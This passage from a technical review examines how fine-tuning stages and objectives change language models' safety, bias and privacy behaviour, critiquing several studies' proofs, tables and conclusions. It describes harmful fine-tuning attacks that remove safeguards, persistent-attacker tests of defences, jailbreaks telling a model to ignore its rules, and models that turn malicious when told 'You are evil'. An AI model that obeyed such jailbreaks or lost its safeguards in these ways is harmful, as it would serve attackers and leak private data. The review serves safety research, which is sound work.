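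Chen and colleagues also give a theorem about a much simplified model that uses a set of features to choose answers. Reliable features always point to the right answer, while unreliable ones sometimes mislead. The researchers treat the attacked model as a weighted average of the original model and one that is nearly ideal for the attacker.

Let v and s be the numbers of reliable and unreliable features in the original model, and v* and s* the numbers in the attacker's ideal model. If the two models share no features, the attack is certain to reduce general ability when

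[(1 − p)(s + s*) + v + v*] / √(s + s*) < [(1 − p)s + v] / √s

where p is the probability that an unreliable feature points to an answer at random. For example, with v = 10, s = 1, v* = 2, s* = 9 and p = 0.5, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 10.5, so the condition holds.

The theorem states only that such numbers exist, and the example confirms this. But the printed proof ends by requiring the left numerator to be smaller than the right one, which is impossible because the left numerator contains everything in the right one and more. More importantly, the theorem does not show that SDD training produces a model with suitable numbers.

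Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat with up to 100 harmful examples. The unprotected model then gave answers with the highest possible harm score 80% of the time, while the model with SDD never did. This measure ignores less harmful answers. On a harm scale from 1 to 5, the model with SDD averaged 1.57 after the largest attack, compared with 4.54 for the unprotected model. Before any attack, the model with SDD averaged 2.14 and the original model 1.06, so adding SDD made the model look somewhat worse.

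The protected model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after an attack, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After harmless fine-tuning, it was 49.1%. SDD is meant to cause this collapse after an attack, but the comparison leaves out the unprotected model's score after the same attack, so it is unclear how much of the collapse SDD caused.

Irrelevant answers are also an odd response to a harmful question. A variant of SDD that puts an explicit refusal before the unrelated answer protected the model about as well as the original.

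### Defences against more persistent attackers

Independent tests have been much less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who tries many versions of an attack, discards models that have collapsed or otherwise lost more than 10% of their score on a knowledge test, and keeps the most harmful of the rest. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the average score with SDD was within 0.04 of the unprotected model's for both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The unprotected Llama averaged 0.85.

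Hossain and colleagues reproduced part of the original finding. SDD protected a model against an attack with 10 examples, and attacks with 50 and 100 examples reduced the model's general ability. They had to train SDD at a higher learning rate than its inventors used, because the original rate gave little protection. The defence therefore seems to work against a single crude attack but not against someone who keeps trying.

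SDD was not unusually weak, since none of the seven defences that Hossain and colleagues rebuilt withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability. In preliminary tests, unprotected models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as vulnerable as small ones.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker continues training. They applied six defences, including SDD, to four models and ran 72 attacks. All 72 left the model more harmful than at release, counting any increase, however small. The average increase was 0.37 on the same scale. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low in one of the four models, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability.

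Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to a weakness that SDD shares with the opposite kind of defence, which tries to stop a model from learning harmful answers at all. Both kinds prepare the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few steps of training. The developer has to set that limit before release, and the attacker can then exceed it.

A company that keeps its model's weights private has more options because it can inspect customers' training data. However, a filter for harmful content would probably miss data like Goel and colleagues' office-assistant answers.

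### How much of this concerns fairness and privacy

Most of these studies measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 484 of the 1,900 questions concern hate speech and 192 concern violations of privacy, together about a third. The researchers plot the results by category but give no exact numbers for these two. They report that attacked models became most vulnerable in the areas of illegal activity, malware, physical harm and fraud. Models attacked with the same data had similar weak points whichever method the attacker used, so the content of the data probably determines which safeguards weaken most.

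Chen and colleagues include discrimination and privacy among the 14 subjects in the data they use to repair the model, but they report only combined scores. Their test also does not measure fair decisions or contextual privacy.

Qi and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo again gave biased answers to prompts that OpenAI had published as examples of successful safety training. They reported individual cases and did not measure how often the biased answers occurred.

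*Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of harmful answers and measured gender bias separately from compliance with harmful requests. Automated attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded 18.8% of the time before fine-tuning, and 42.5% and 61.7% of the time after fine-tuning on the two sets. Gender bias changed little. The harmful answers were about subjects such as crime, fraud and misinformation, so the training gave the model no stereotypes to imitate. Training on examples full of stereotypes might have had a different effect, and other kinds of bias may have changed.

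*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the clearest result for privacy as a separate category. It describes a filter that uses a model's activations to find and remove harmful training examples. The filter made the fine-tuned model less harmful in all 14 categories tested. Harmfulness fell by 48% to 49% for controversial political topics and for terrorism and organised crime, and least for privacy violations. This may be because a harmful answer about privacy can look like an ordinary one, since an address or a diagnosis is harmful only when it reaches the wrong person.

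## Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement or preference learning

Developers of chat models usually follow SFT with preference learning or RL, so a fault in the finished model could come from any of these stages. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), Li and colleagues tested four models before SFT, after SFT, and after further training with either PPO or DPO. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. Leaks of personal information rose by about 12%, mostly during PPO or DPO.

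These results don't support a simple ranking of the methods, because SFT did more harm on one measure and PPO and DPO did more on the other. The experiment also dates from 2024 and used models that were already outdated. Part of the rise in agreement may come from a growing tendency to answer "yes", and recent chat models rarely agree with such statements.

### One dataset for every stage

Li and colleagues started with four models that had only been pretrained: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They trained these models on about 100,000 items from HH, a public Anthropic dataset meant to teach general helpfulness and harmlessness. Each item contains a conversation with a preferred and a rejected reply.

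SFT used only the preferred replies. DPO used both replies in each comparison, and PPO used a reward model that another team had trained on the same comparisons. This reward model picked the preferred reply 69% of the time on new examples. PPO and DPO started from the same fine-tuned model.

| Test | Change from start to finish | Stage with most of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes | up about 150% | SFT |
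| Leaks of personal information | up about 12% | PPO or DPO |
| Failure to recognise wrong actions | down about 31% | spread over both |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | down about 25% | SFT |
| Toxic language | no clear change | none |

Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. These changes are too small to be certain, but the same data may explain both. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred replies, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO rely on comparisons in which the more toxic reply is usually the rejected one.

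Using one dataset throughout avoids a problem with the Olmo 3 results, where each stage had different data. But SFT always came first, so it had to turn a text predictor into an assistant, while PPO and DPO only had to adjust the assistant. This order may explain some of the difference between the methods. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses part of the problem by comparing five sequences, including two that start with SFT and then apply DPO and GRPO in opposite orders. It studies models' values, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for fairness and privacy.

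The four models also received very different training. The SFT learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for the smallest model and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the two largest, so differences between the models may not be due to size.

### Agreeing with stereotypes, or just saying yes

The bias test has 1,152 statements, which pair each of 24 groups with each of 16 stereotypes in three wordings. Each prompt ends with "Between Yes and No, I choose", and the bias score is the share of "yes" answers.

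Li and colleagues suggest that the models became sycophantic, meaning that they learned to agree with users. In the HH data, a helpful assistant often goes along with what the user wants, and SFT would teach the model to do the same. But the prompt introduces each stereotype only as "a statement" and never says that the user believes it, so a model would have to guess the user's opinion in order to agree with it.

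The ethics test suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the models may have become more likely to say "yes" to everything. Li and colleagues asked whether each of 983 actions was morally wrong. They had selected only wrong actions, so "yes" was always the correct answer. A greater tendency to say "yes" would therefore make a model seem more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second, as these models did. Sycophancy does not predict the second result, because the user expresses no view about the action.

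A habit of saying "yes" probably explains only part of the results. On the ethics test, the share of "no" answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. If all the other answers were "yes", the share of "yes" rose from about 43% to 61%. On the bias test, the share of "yes" more than doubled. The models may have learned both to say "yes" more often and to agree with statements in particular. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test and reversed stereotypes to the bias test would have separated these two effects.

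A comparison across training stages requires the base models to give meaningful answers. Li and colleagues report that all four base models answered "yes" or "no" to every prompt, which is unsurprising because the prompt stops mid-sentence and either word completes it. Answering in the right format does not show that a model considered the statement. In one printed example, a model rejects the claim that Black people are drug addicts, but its reason is that "addict" is a very strong word.

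The test also recorded only one answer per prompt, with almost no randomness. Suppose that, on half of the prompts, a model gives "yes" a probability of 45% before SFT and 55% afterwards. Its answers to those prompts would all change from "no" to "yes", raising the bias score by 50 points, although the probability of "yes" rose by only 10 percentage points on each.

The low score before training is therefore weak evidence that the base models were fair. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* avoids this problem by putting SFT first in every sequence, partly to teach the model to answer with the number of an option, so the later stages start from a model that can answer in the test's format. However, this design cannot measure how SFT itself changed the model's opinions.

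A chatbot that endorses four out of five stereotypes is a bad product whatever the reason, but the remedy depends on the cause, which is uncertain. If the model has learned to please users, the developer needs training examples of polite disagreement. If it has only learned to say "yes", a more balanced set of yes-or-no questions might be enough.

### Leaks from conversations

For the privacy test, Li and colleagues wrote 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 types of personal information. A typical prompt lists four people's phone numbers, marked as private, and asks for one of them. Li and colleagues think PPO and DPO increased the leaks because comparisons based on helpfulness reward a model for doing what the user has just asked.

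This is plausible, but to leak the right number, a model must also be able to find it in the list. A similar test of Llama 2 in *Decomposed Trust* illustrates the problem. When the prompt contained examples of disclosure, the 7-billion-parameter base model leaked personal information 0.92% of the time and refused 0.21% of the time. In the other 99% of cases it did neither, so its low leak rate was mostly due to a failure to answer the question.

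The larger base model, with 13 billion weights, leaked 33.5% of the time on the same test. The chat model of that size leaked 34.8% of the time, even though it refused nearly all the other requests. An increase in leaks can therefore mean that a model has become more capable. This explanation is less convincing for Li and colleagues' result, because most of the increase came after SFT, when the models had already learned to hold a conversation.

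PPO and DPO do not have to increase leaks. Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models with SFT and RL, and Li and colleagues note that the training data had additional safety labels. When the prompt told these models to protect the information and gave examples, they refused over 99% of requests and leaked nothing. The HH comparisons were not selected for privacy, so results from training on them may not apply to RL that rewards privacy directly.

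*Decomposed Trust* also tests whether models recite email addresses from the Enron emails, a public collection that many developers use in pretraining. Each prompt contains the 200 tokens before an address in the original text. The table compares the base and chat models with chat models that the researchers fine-tuned further on maths or programming.

| Model | Refused, 7B | Leaked, 7B | Refused, 13B | Leaked, 13B |
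|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.1% | 2.12% | 0.2% | 1.91% |
| Chat | 77.1% | 0.00% | 58.1% | 0.02% |
| Chat, then programming | 59.4% | 0.02% | 46.1% | 0.08% |
| Chat, then maths | 33.6% | 0.38% | 36.0% | 0.71% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated maths problems more than halved how often the smaller chat model refused to reveal email addresses. Leaks increased but stayed below 1%, so the models kept most of their protection. They may have become less likely to refuse without becoming much better at recalling the addresses.

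The effect of the same training on base models is unclear. One table gives a leak rate of 3.99% for the 13-billion-parameter base model after maths training, and another gives the same figure for that model without it. The tables conflict in the same way for the 7-billion-parameter model, so at least one table must be mislabelled.

The paper's fairness results cannot be used to compare the stages, because they cover only base models and compressed versions of them. The models predicted people's incomes from census records. For the smaller base model, the difference in favourable predictions between groups was only 0.17%, but this may not show that the model is fair, because its accuracy was 74.9%. If three quarters of the people in the test had low incomes, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap between groups.

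### Tracing the changes to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the training examples that caused the changes. They used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test answer z′ would change if a training example z counted for more:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights change. Without H, the expression would be the same product of two gradients that predicts whether a training step on privacy examples helps or harms fairness. A negative value means that giving z more weight would lower the loss on z′.

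Calculating H for billions of weights is impractical, so the researchers used an approximation designed for models trained with LoRA. They had fully fine-tuned their models, so they first compressed each model's changes into LoRA's form, at rank 4. The test answers were the model's own answers before and after a stage. For PPO, they measured the influence on the reward model, because no single loss connects the HH examples to the language model.

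Li and colleagues then calculated a contribution score for each stage by averaging the examples' influence, dividing by the largest single influence and reversing the sign. Dividing by the largest influence makes the scores hard to compare. If 1,000 examples have equal influence, the score is 1 or −1. If one of them becomes 100 times as influential, the size of the score falls to about 0.011, although the total influence has grown. For SFT's effect on truthfulness in the largest Pythia model, the score was 0.021, which they attribute to a few examples with a very strong influence.

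The theoretical justification also has a gap. Li and colleagues argue that the approximation is sound because the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped. For the argument to hold, the losses would have to be convex as functions of the neural network's weights, and they are not.

As a check, the researchers chose training examples that they thought looked harmful, and the scores mostly matched their expectations. They suggest using the scores to remove the worst examples but did not retrain a model without them. Until someone does, the method is a way to find suspicious examples for people to read, and the sycophancy explanation remains untested.

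### Newer models after the same stages

Results from newer models make a general link between SFT and stereotypes look doubtful. Yahia and colleagues saw little change in Olmo 2's preference for stereotypes during the stages after pretraining. Changes in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 were also modest, and their direction varied with the model and the type of bias. The parts of the network responsible for the preference stayed largely the same too. Corrupting the word for the group in a sentence removed about as much of the preference after the later stages as before them.

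Their test compares sentence probabilities, so a habit of saying "yes" cannot affect it. The contrast with Li and colleagues' result fits the idea that SFT mainly changed how the older models answered questions. But the training data also differed, and developers have had several years to improve it.

The effect of a training stage can depend more on its data than on its method. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested two versions of Olmo 3, one trained for chat and one for reasoning, that both went through SFT, DPO and RL. In the chat version, the preference for harmless options stayed flat through SFT and emerged at the DPO stage. The reasoning version never developed it. The paper attributes the difference to the DPO data, which ranked responses by the assistant's conduct for the chat version and by the quality of reasoning for the reasoning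 version. A developer who tested only the chat version might have concluded that DPO generally makes models prefer harmless options.

### Models trained to reason

Many developers now add a stage that teaches a chat model to reason step by step before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing this: SFT on written reasoning, RL with GRPO or a similar algorithm, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. The study tested published models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights against ordinary chat models of the same size.

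Their stereotypes come from the same collection that Li and colleagues used, but the prompt presents each as the user's own view, which tests sycophancy more directly. With a neutral prompt, chat models with at least 3 billion weights gave a stereotyped response at most 2% of the time, and the 1.5-billion-weight model did so 16% of the time. A judge model scored the responses, so these rates are not strictly comparable with the 80% that Li and colleagues found. Still, the difference is large enough to show that SFT followed by other training does not always produce a model that endorses stereotypes.

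In the privacy test, the prompt contains personal information about five people, and the model has to provide some of it. In one version, the prompt also includes three example refusals to follow. The table shows the individual models' percentages averaged separately for the ordinary chat models and the corresponding reasoning models. A general jailbreak is a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules without naming a group to attack.

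| Route to reasoning | Stereotypes, neutral prompt | Stereotypes, general jailbreak | Leaks, no examples | Leaks, after three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.8 → 4.5 | 1.8 → 6.8 | 85.8 → 96.7 | 31.6 → 82.7 |
| RL | 5.7 → 14.4 | 2.0 → 11.2 | 92.5 → 88.5 | 14.1 → 14.0 |
| Distillation | 4.5 → 10.5 | 1.8 → 8.8 | 85.3 → 81.5 | 27.9 → 5.1 |

Kini and colleagues conclude that SFT caused the largest and most consistent losses across their six areas, which also included toxicity and ethics. Their privacy results support this conclusion. Models trained with SFT mostly ignored the examples of refusal, while distilled models followed them better than ordinary chat models did. But for stereotypes, SFT did the least damage and RL the most. The ranking of the methods depends on the behaviour, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, although here SFT was worse for privacy and better for fairness.

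The paper's averages can mislead because they compare all three routes with a common baseline. Under jailbreaks aimed at a particular group, for instance, SFT slightly raised the average rate of stereotyped responses, from 18.0% in the corresponding chat models to 19.9%, but the common baseline of 26.6% makes this look like a reduction. The paper also describes SFT's effect on privacy as "marginal gains", which is true only when the prompt contains examples of disclosure, where leaks fell from 96.5% to 88.2%.

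The training routes overlap, and each is represented by only three or four models, so one model can dominate a route's average. Of the three RL models in the stereotype test, DeepScaleR (1.5 billion weights) gave a stereotyped response to 43% of neutral prompts. The other two did so for less than 0.2%.

DeepScaleR's results are also very close to those of the distilled model of the same size, which scored 39%. This is probably because DeepScaleR's developers applied RL to that distilled model. If so, most of DeepScaleR's stereotyping was there before RL began, and the ordinary chat model is the wrong baseline. RL would then have added about 4 points to its stereotyping and raised its leak rate after examples of refusal from 4.6% to 6.4%.

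SFT and distillation also overlap, because developers usually distil a reasoning model by SFT on a stronger model's answers. The two routes may therefore share an objective but differ in their examples, the number of examples and the starting model. If so, the gap between 82.7% and 5.1% in the last column is evidence of how much these choices matter, but only weak evidence about SFT as a method.

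**Missing answers that count as refusals.** Some of the losses after SFT may occur because the models fail to answer in the expected form. The SFT model with 1.5 billion parameters "refused" every short ethics question when the prompt had no examples, but none when it had five. Five examples would be unlikely to remove a real reluctance to judge so completely. All three SFT models also scored zero on news questions that required an exact answer, although 5% to 14% of their responses contained the correct answer.

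The smallest SFT model scored 42.4% on a set of maths problems, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary chat model, so the training also failed at its main purpose, which was to improve reasoning. Its poor results on other tests may reflect a badly trained model. But the leaks are harder to explain as a problem with the format, because the test counts a leak only when the model produces the personal information.

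Kini and colleagues suggest that the losses come from drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. On news questions, the divergence was 294 for the smallest SFT model, 8 for the RL model and 12 for the distilled one. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are summed over every token, so longer reasoning raises the total even if each token differs only a little. They did not measure drift on the stereotype or privacy prompts, where it would be most relevant.

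A cleaner test would use each method to train a copy of the same chat model on the same questions, then measure stereotypes and leaks in each copy. It would also have to match the amount of training, since a few passes over a small set of examples and a long RL run can change a model by very different amounts.

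## Six training objectives compared on the same data

Training methods are hard to compare when they use different data and starting models, as with the reasoning models that Kini and colleagues tested. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues removed most of these differences by fine-tuning copies of the same chat models with six training objectives, using the same source data, LoRA settings and learning rate.

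The study concludes that the training objective hardly affects safety when there is little training data, and that ORPO and a KL penalty best limit the damage to safety when there is more. The averages in its results contradict part of this conclusion. The study also shows little about fairness or privacy, because scores on its one test of gender bias barely changed and it did not test privacy.

The researchers mainly used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated some runs on four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They trained the models on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of harmless text, drawn from school maths problems in GSM8K, engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity advice. If a maths problem and its solution take about 200 tokens, that is roughly 125 to 4,000 examples.

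### What each objective adds to SFT

The baseline, L_SFT, is the ordinary SFT loss for a prompt x.

**Conditional fine-tuning** keeps this loss but puts a marker c, meaning "safe" or "unsafe", in front of the prompt:

L = −Σ log p(token | c, x, earlier tokens)

The model can then learn to give unsafe answers only after the "unsafe" marker, and the developer always supplies the "safe" marker when the model is in use. The training data must include both safe and unsafe answers. If every answer has the same marker, the method is ordinary SFT with a slightly longer prompt.

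**Inoculation prompting** also changes only the prompt. It adds an explicit request for bad behaviour, which turns x into x′:

L = −Σ log p(token | x′, earlier tokens)

Suppose a developer has useful customer-service data in which some answers make sexist assumptions. She adds "Rely on gender stereotypes" to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. The model can learn to be sexist when told to, so training may change its answers to ordinary prompts less.

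Vennemeyer and colleagues added requests to misbehave to half of their prompts, but their data was harmless and they don't mention changing the answers. The model may therefore have seen a request for a logical fallacy followed by a correct solution. That would teach it to ignore such requests, which could make it harder to attack even if inoculation had no effect.

**DPO** adds a rejected answer y⁻ but drops the SFT term that makes the preferred answer y⁺ likely. The paper prints it without the usual frozen reference model:

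L = −log σ( β [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] )

If the researchers trained with this version, nothing in the loss tied the model to its starting point.

**ORPO** keeps the SFT term for y⁺ and adds a comparison between the odds of the two answers. Hong and colleagues calculate the odds from P, an average probability per token, so that long answers are not penalised for their length. Suppose P is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.6 for the rejected one. The odds, P / (1 − P), are then 4 and 1.5, a ratio of 2.67. The gradient of the comparison contains the factor 1 / (1 + ratio), which is 0.27. If the two values of P were swapped, the factor would be 0.73, so the comparison acts most strongly on pairs that the model gets wrong. *Objective Matters* prints a ratio of probabilities instead of a ratio of odds, which would weaken the contrast.

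Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace SFT followed by DPO with a single stage. To test helpfulness, they had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The small model Phi-2 won 48% of comparisons after SFT alone, 51% after SFT and DPO, and 72% after ORPO.

**The KL penalty** discourages the model from moving away from its original predictions. *Objective Matters* prints the loss with a minus sign before the penalty. Because training minimises the loss, that version would reward the model for moving as far away as possible. The intended form has a plus sign:

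L = L_SFT + λ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), where D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(z) log [π(z) / π_ref(z)]

The sum runs over every possible next token z. In the earlier example, SFT raised the probability of "doubt" from 0.2 to 0.5, while "think" fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and everything else fell from 0.5 to 0.3. Treating everything else as one token, the divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.22

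Vennemeyer and colleagues set λ to 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0002, compared with an SFT loss of 0.69 on "doubt". With a penalty this small, the model should behave almost exactly like one trained with plain SFT.

The data also differed slightly across the six objectives. DPO and ORPO used rejected answers that included unsafe responses, which gave them information about safety that plain SFT lacked. This cannot fully explain ORPO's good results, because DPO had the same information and did worse.

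### Results as training grew longer

The researchers tried to provoke harmful answers with five jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the attacks succeeded about equally often for every objective. The researchers report that with more training, their success rate rose fastest for SFT and DPO and ended lowest for ORPO.

The ORPO model was about as safe as the model with inoculation prompting but solved fewer maths problems. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, attacks on the ORPO model succeeded 8.7% of the time, and it solved 60.0% of the problems. The model with inoculation prompting had an attack rate of 9.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and solved 73.5%.

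For the second safety measure, personality, the researchers asked the models questions designed to detect narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the trait. That probability rose after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting, but did not change significantly at any amount of training with ORPO or the KL penalty.

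ORPO may have kept the model's personality stable partly because the model learned less. The ORPO model reached 60.0% accuracy, so it may have changed about as much as an SFT model does after much shorter training, when the SFT model's personality has also barely changed. The KL penalty also led to smaller gains on the task. Comparing models at equal accuracy would show whether either objective keeps personality more stable than SFT does when the models have learned the task equally well.

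ORPO also does not protect a model's safeguards by itself. When Zhang and colleagues used it with harmful answers marked as preferred, it removed safeguards slightly more effectively on average than full fine-tuning did.

### Averages that contradict the trend

The paper also averages each method's attack success over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training. The table shows these averages for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

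| Objective | Maths | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable, especially on the maths and engineering data. On maths, however, SFT had a lower average (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 9.7) than every method except ORPO, and the KL penalty had the highest (9.9 to 13.1). These two intervals do not overlap. On the other three datasets, all six intervals overlap, so the averages do not distinguish the methods.

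Averaging over different amounts of training can hide a steep rise. Suppose attack success with SFT was 5%, 6%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13% after six increasing amounts of training, and with the KL penalty it was always 11.5%. The averages would be 8.5% and 11.5%, as in the table, even though SFT would be more vulnerable after the longest training.

But this requires SFT to be much safer than the KL penalty at the start, and the paper's other main finding is that the objectives barely differed at the start. If all the methods had started level and SFT had risen fastest, SFT would have the highest average. The three claims cannot all be true of the same data. They may conflict because the paper's clearest graph of the trend covers one jailbreak while the table covers all five, or because the table contains a mistake. Either way, the results do not support choosing a KL penalty to resist jailbreaks.

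### How strong a KL penalty needs to be

Increasing the weight of the penalty increases its effect, as the table shows. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter chat models on maths or programming and measured changes in behaviour such as refusal, truthfulness and bias. They used a statistical test with a five-point margin to class each measure as shifted, equivalent to the original model or indeterminate. After plain SFT, 33 of the 112 measures were equivalent and 47 were indeterminate.

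| λ | Average change (points) | Measures shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

Even a λ of 0.05, 50 times the value in *Objective Matters*, made little difference. The two studies may have scaled the penalty differently. If software sums the penalty over a whole answer but averages the SFT loss over its tokens, a small λ has a much larger effect. Otherwise, a λ of 0.001 seems too small to have kept a model's personality steady.

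A KL penalty limits improvements as well as damage. Across four models, Elcock and colleagues found that plain SFT improved 28 of 60 results and worsened 30. They also found that RL with GRPO changed behaviour by 1.5 points on average, compared with 5.0 for SFT. The RL runs used a learning rate two to four times lower, which may account for some of that difference.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how one model picks up unwanted traits from another's answers. After plain SFT, 29.6% of a Qwen model's answers were misaligned. A penalty with λ = 0.5 reduced this only to 26.3%. With λ = 5, it fell to 3.6%, but a score for how faithfully the model did its training task also dropped, from 0.999 to 0.876.

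A narrower penalty, which applied only when the model drifted too far along one monitored direction, reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% without hurting performance on the task. To use this penalty, a developer has to know which direction to monitor. For contextual privacy, an obvious candidate would be the direction that Goel and colleagues calculated from safe and leaky answers.

### Limits of inoculation prompting

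Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no extra data and kept accuracy high. Two earlier papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* describe its weaknesses. In one, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer must know the bad behaviour in advance to ask for it in the prompt. Their early experiments suggest that the protection may weaken as training continues. In two of their six models, the method also made the model more likely to misbehave when told to.

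Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that a model still learns the behaviour it has been inoculated against. They fine-tuned models on insecure computer code, which can make a model malicious in general, and inoculated them with a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The models behaved well by default, but telling them "You are evil" easily made them malicious again, and even an instruction to write secure code did so to some extent.

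The method might suit the eager office assistant whose answers caused privacy collapse. A developer could add "Use any information you can reach, without asking" to every training prompt and leave it out after training. But the model might leak information whenever a user's instructions resembled that sentence, and users who want quick results often write such instructions.

### Little evidence on bias and none on privacy

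*Objective Matters* measured gender bias with Winogender, which tests how a model matches pronouns to people with different occupations. Scores for gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness stayed largely stable for most objectives as training grew longer. SFT did little harm on Winogender, so the other objectives had little harm to prevent.

Elcock and colleagues tested bias more thoroughly, using BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which checks whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. SFT changed safety, factual accuracy and answers about accepting human control the most. The models' internal representation of stereotypes stayed fairly stable, while their representation of refusal shifted. Maths and programming data may have little effect on bias, in which case no objective would show much advantage.

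Neither study trained a model on fairness or privacy examples, so neither shows which objective could teach one without damaging the other. Qian and colleagues' data would allow a direct test. BeaverTails contains both safe and unsafe answers, so it could supply the pairs for ORPO and DPO. Researchers could also compute the KL penalty on fairness questions while training on privacy answers, which would protect fairness directly.

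### Limiting each update

Other researchers have changed how the SFT loss treats each token, without adding bad answers or altering the prompts. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed the limit on updates from PPO. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability under a recently saved copy of the model. Training maximises the average of

min( r, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) )

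where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Because every example counts as good, the lower limit never matters and the expression equals min(r, 1 + ε). The token pulls on the weights as it would in SFT until its probability has grown by the factor 1 + ε, and then stops until the next copy.

With ε = 0.28, a token whose probability starts at 0.10 stops contributing once it passes 0.128. If the next copy of the model is saved at that point, the limit rises to 0.164. Reaching 0.5 takes about seven copies, whereas ordinary SFT could make the same change in one large step. Saving new copies is essential. The model learned little maths when Zhu and colleagues kept comparing it with its original version.

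Two chat models were trained on long solutions to maths problems. The table shows average scores on maths, average scores on seven other tests, and the score on one of those seven, IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: maths | Other tests | Instructions | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Other tests | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
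| SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT with KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Models trained with proximal SFT learned almost as much maths as those trained with ordinary SFT and kept most of their ability to follow instructions. Models trained with the KL penalty did not, although the penalty was as strong as the one that halved the changes in Elcock and colleagues' experiment. Starting with a short period of ordinary SFT raised the maths scores above those of SFT alone, but instruction following then fell as far as with SFT.

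Much of the advantage disappears when SFT uses a lower learning rate. Qwen scored 68.9 on instruction following after ordinary SFT at a quarter of the original rate, closing about three quarters of the gap. Its scores on two maths competitions fell by less than one point. A lower rate is therefore worth trying before changing the loss.

In some of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a judge model to rate answers to general requests, which they describe as testing human values. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on the preferred answers from a public dataset. On one such test, AlpacaEval 2, the model won 12.2% of comparisons after SFT and 11.8% after Proximal SFT. After a further round of DPO, it won 17.0% and 23.3% respectively. Proximal SFT gave DPO a better starting point but was no better than SFT on its own. None of the tests covered bias or privacy.

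### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

SFT pulls hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied a family of losses that changes this. For a token with probability p, the loss is

(1 − p^α) / α

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the SFT loss. At α = 1 it is 1 − p. The pull on the token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability, is

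p^α (1 − p)

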